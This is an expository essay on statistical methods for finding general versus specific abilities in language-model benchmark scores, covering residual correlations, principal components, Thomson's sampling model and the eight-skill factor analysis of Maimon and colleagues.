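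Comparing the ratios of slopes to loadings is also important. A correlation between slopes and loadings isn't enough, because a test on which all models score within a narrow range will have both a small slope and a small loading.

Hardy and colleagues found that the slope against model size was steep for the general factor and nearly flat for most of the specific factors. This is some evidence that size acts mainly through a shared ability. However, differences in size also helped determine the general factor itself, so part of this result was to be expected.

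The test is more demanding when it includes several causes. The twin study *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations to be morally principled* explains that if genes and environment affect people's answers only through a single trait, both must have the same pattern of loadings. For language models, size and training data could take the place of genes and environment. If both worked through one ability, the ratio between the effect of a tenfold increase in size and the effect of a tenfold increase in data would be the same for every skill.

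The slopes that Cai and colleagues estimated give a ratio of 2.2 for common sense and 1.5 for reasoning, but only about 0.6 for mathematics and for following instructions. These estimates are quite uncertain, but they don't look like the effects of two causes on a single ability. At least some of the benefit of size and data must be specific to particular skills.

### Reading the pattern of residuals

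If all the residual correlations between tests are positive, and they are strongest between the tests with the highest factor loadings, a single shared ability that model size doesn't account for could explain the whole pattern. A single uncontrolled confounder, such as the amount of training data, could also explain it.

Residuals can also form clusters, with mathematics tests correlating with one another and programming tests with one another, but almost no correlation between the two groups. Size would then be the only link between the groups, and each might measure a distinct ability. But tests can also cluster because they share an answer format or are similarly difficult. To separate the effects of subject and format, an analyst could include multiple-choice and written tests of both subjects. If the tests cluster by subject instead of format, the clusters are more likely to reflect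 abilities.

A trade-off between abilities should produce negative correlations, for example if developers with fixed budgets must choose between training on code and training on scientific texts. Negative correlations can also come from a badly fitting curve, or from subtracting a variable that includes the abilities being compared.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) deliberately subtracts such a variable. It predicts each model's score on the science test GPQA Diamond from its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of autonomous programming. It calls models that score above the prediction "reasoning-rich" and those that score below it "coding-rich". It then averages the residuals of each developer's models to profile that developer.

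The labels "reasoning-rich" and "coding-rich" can mislead, because a regression line predicts scores closer to the average than the scores it is given. Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.8 and a model is two standard deviations above average on both. From the model's programming score, the line predicts a science score 1.6 standard deviations above average, so the model has a residual of +0.4 and looks reasoning-rich. Predicting programming from science instead makes the same model look coding-rich, although it is equally good at both.

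### Many small causes can look like one ability

Even perfectly uniform positive correlations don't show that a single ability exists. Shalizi (2007) makes this argument about human intelligence in *g, a Statistical Myth*. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, if all the correlations between tests are positive, every test loads positively on the leading factor. Finding such a factor therefore adds nothing to the observation that the tests correlate positively.

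The theorem doesn't guarantee that the factor is large, but it often is. Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations for five imaginary tests, with no cause behind them. A single factor described 47% of the variance on average.

A second simulation shows how a general factor can come from thousands of unrelated abilities. It adapts a model that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in the 1910s:

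1. Create a pool of 500 independent abilities.
2. For each of 11 tests, draw between 1 and 500 abilities at random from the pool, and add up to 500 that only this test uses.
3. Give 1,000 simulated people random values for all the abilities, 2,766 in total.
4. Add up the abilities each test uses, plus a little noise, to get the scores.

One factor explained 47.8% of the variance in the scores, and the data passed a standard test for having only one factor. Across 1,000 repetitions, one factor explained an average of 29%.

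The arithmetic explains why this happens. If two tests draw n_i and n_j abilities from the pool, they will have about n_i × n_j / 500 in common by chance. Let N_i and N_j be the total number of abilities each uses. Ignoring the small amount of noise, the expected correlation is

(n_i / √(500 N_i)) × (n_j / √(500 N_j))

This is a product of one number for each test, exactly as in a model with a single factor. In Shalizi's simulation, the first test used 506 abilities, 478 of them shared, which gives a loading of 0.95. The software estimated a loading of 0.955, even though the simulation had no such factor.

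Language models could easily work like this. Nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand English, follow instructions and keep track of details, and most also require some general knowledge. If developers improve these skills independently, tests that use overlapping sets of them will have positive residual correlations. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that, on this theory, the correlations would disappear if researchers could build tests that each measure only one thing.

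*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes between a general factor that causes test performance and one that is a consequence of it. A stock market index is like the second kind. It summarises share prices and may help to predict them, but it doesn't cause them.

### What defenders of a general factor reply

Shalizi accepts that a real general ability may exist but objects to inferring it from correlations alone. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post replying to Shalizi's essay, agrees that positive correlations always produce a leading factor, but disputes the claim that intelligence tests correlate because psychologists design them to.

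Several teams tried to build tests of independent abilities and failed. One example is the 1989 revision of the Woodcock-Johnson test, whose developers regarded the general factor as a statistical artefact. All 29 subtests still correlated positively with one another, and in a later analysis, a general factor accounted for 59% of the common variance. In another study, one group of people took 42 tests from three batteries. All 861 correlations between the tests were positive, and the general factors of the three batteries were statistically indistinguishable.

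This is good evidence that the correlations in people aren't an accident of test design, but weaker evidence that they have a single cause. In Thomson's model, tests from different batteries also draw at random from the same pool, so the formula above applies to them too, and the batteries should have nearly the same general factor. Different general factors would be a problem for the model only if each battery drew on its own part of the pool.

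Epoch AI suggests testing AI models similarly, by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores still correlate with general capability. But nobody outside the developers knows what the models were trained on, so it is hard to say what is unusual for them. The available benchmarks could also be unrepresentative, because those on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

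*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* used data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Abilities that help each other grow will correlate even without a common cause, and this explanation fit the changes better than a general factor did.

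Psychologists have also disagreed about whether residual correlations can rule out this explanation. Gignac argued in 2016 that the associations left between groups of tests were evidence against it. *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"* (2016) used simulations to show that his main premise was wrong.

Researchers can also train a language model on one skill and see which others improve. Jin and colleagues trained models to follow instructions, which hardly affected their mathematics performance, but many more such experiments are needed to show how general the effects of training are.

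### Removing the first component instead of size

Some researchers look for distinct abilities by removing the first principal component from the scores instead of controlling for model size. This removes whatever the tests share, including any shared ability, so negative correlations in what remains don't rule it out.

Krakauer removed the first component and, separately, a straight-line trend in release date from the same data. The data covered 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, a test of programming. Parameter counts were available for only 13 of the 39 models in the full collection, which is too few for a useful analysis of size. The two subtractions had opposite results:

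| Residual correlation | After removing release date | After removing the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.71 | −0.24 |
| Number of positive pairs | 10 | 3 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | 0.47 | −0.80 |

The remaining correlations average about −0.24, which is what subtracting the first component would produce whether or not models trade one capability for another. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, from 0.44 to 0.46, so it is practically the average of a model's five standardised scores. Subtracting an average from five numbers leaves residuals that add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. Krakauer instead interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one capability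 at the expense of another.

Because the residuals always add up to zero, the variance of their sum is zero as well. With K benchmarks whose residuals have the same variance, v, and an average covariance of c, this means that

Kv + K(K − 1)c = 0

The average correlation, c/v, is therefore −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five benchmarks. This would be true even if each score were just general ability plus pure noise. With 19 benchmarks, the average would be only −0.06, so trade-offs will seem strongest in studies with few benchmarks.

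The individual pairs are more informative if compared with −0.25 instead of zero. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Both correlations are far above −0.25, so each pair probably shares something beyond the first component. Krakauer calls the first pair "reasoning" and the second "execution", meaning the ability to carry out a procedure step by step.

Difficulty could also explain the grouping, since GSM8K's grade-school problems and MATH's competition problems both test mathematics but ended up in different groups. Subtracting a straight-line effect of general ability leaves similar errors in tests of similar difficulty, just as subtracting a straight-line effect of size does.

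Whatever the groups reflect accounts for a small part of the differences between these models. The first component captured 90% of the variance and the second 6.6%. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor, but it could not have done so with these data. The five eigenvalues must add up to 5 and the first was 4.50, so the second could be at most 0.50, below the threshold of 1.48 for keeping it.

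Krakauer also checked whether the groups were stable over time, reasoning that stable groups would reflect how the models work, while unstable ones would reflect the mix of models in the sample. The residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 0.13 among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer again attributes the drop to specialisation. But with seven models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.13 runs from about −0.69 to 0.80, and MATH and GPQA Diamond were one of ten pairs whose correlation could have changed.

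In a version with four benchmarks, four of the six pairs had negative correlations in both periods, which Krakauer takes as a sign of real trade-offs. But the expected average correlation for four benchmarks is −0.33, so most pairs should be negative in any period.

### What is left in newer models

Epoch AI's second principal component is a better-known example of what remains after removing general capability. Its largest positive weights are on The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and a test based on the factory-building game Factorio (0.33), all of which require a model to act on its own. Its largest negative weights are on two vision tests (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

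The negative weights in this component mean that the Claude models at one end do worse at mathematics than their overall level would suggest, not that they are necessarily bad at it. Some negative weights are unavoidable because the second component must be uncorrelated with the first, whose main weights are all positive. GPT-5, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-4o, all from OpenAI, are at the other end.

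Epoch AI uses the component to weigh two explanations for general capability. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Anthropic focused on programming and similar tasks, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as a little evidence for the contingent world.

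This is only weak evidence, partly because the component was borderline significant and partly because many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled the gaps using the five most similar models. A Claude model's closest matches may often be other Claude models, which would make the family look more uniform than it is.

Later results show the same profile without relying on principal components. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' results in each subject with their Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Nearly every generation did better at software engineering than expected from its index. The models' relative weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level. If so, a relative weakness can shrink within a few generations, which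 would be surprising if a fixed trade-off caused it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the index, acknowledges that one number can't fully describe a model but finds that the index predicts most scores well. Zhu's prediction test is consistent with this, since three factors did only slightly better than one index.

Components after the second are even harder to interpret. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed results on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The second component, which captured only 3.8% of the variance, separated models built for programming from general-purpose ones. The fourth seemed to contrast systems programming with data science. But only the first two components reappeared when the analysis used different subsets of the models, so a plausible name for a component is no evidence that the ability exists outside the sample.

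### Eight skills and a check for new benchmarks

*From Benchmarks to Skills* divides performance much more finely. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they call skills:

- general language understanding
- drawing inferences from short texts
- understanding long documents
- following instructions truthfully
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgement
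- precision
- graduate-level reasoning.

The eight factors were stable in some respects. All of them reappeared with little change when the researchers left out a random 30% of the models, and leaving out any one task made even less difference. But some of the factors were weak. The highest loading on social and ethical judgement was 0.38, so that factor explained only about 14% of the variance in the task that depended on it most.

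The average of the eight skills also didn't measure overall quality better than a plain average of the task scores. Maimon and colleagues compared both averages for 13 models with Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. The skill average had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ranking, compared with 0.86 for the task average. They attribute the higher correlation to a few tasks that closely match what voters reward, and consider the skills more useful for showing how models with similar rankings differ.

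The researchers also use residuals to judge whether a new benchmark measures anything new. They reconstruct its scores from the eight skills and calculate the mean squared difference from the actual scores. They treat an error above 0.10, or 10% of the variance if the scores are standardised, as a sign of novelty. Other checks include whether another task already predicts the scores and whether adding the benchmark changes the factors. In a trial on the existing tasks, they found two tests of recognising positive and negative reviews redundant, while GPQA and a test of resisting common misconceptions were distinctive.

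This is a more direct way to look for distinct capabilities than controlling for size, because it removes everything the known skills can predict. But a large error can also mean that the benchmark is noisy. To check, one could split its questions into two halves and calculate the residuals for each. If the same models do better than predicted on both halves, the benchmark measures something consistent that the eight skills miss; otherwise, the error is mostly chance.

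The same approach can show whether newer models have abilities that older ones lacked. Maimon and colleagues estimated the skills from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones. The error rose from 0.10 for the earlier models to between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. They conclude that the newer models had changed in their existing skills but had not gained new ones, but an error three to four times as large supports that only weakly. The newer models may differ in ways the eight factors don't capture, or the relationship between tasks and skills may have changed. Repeating the factor analysis with many newer models would show whether a ninth factor appears or the original eight no longer hold.
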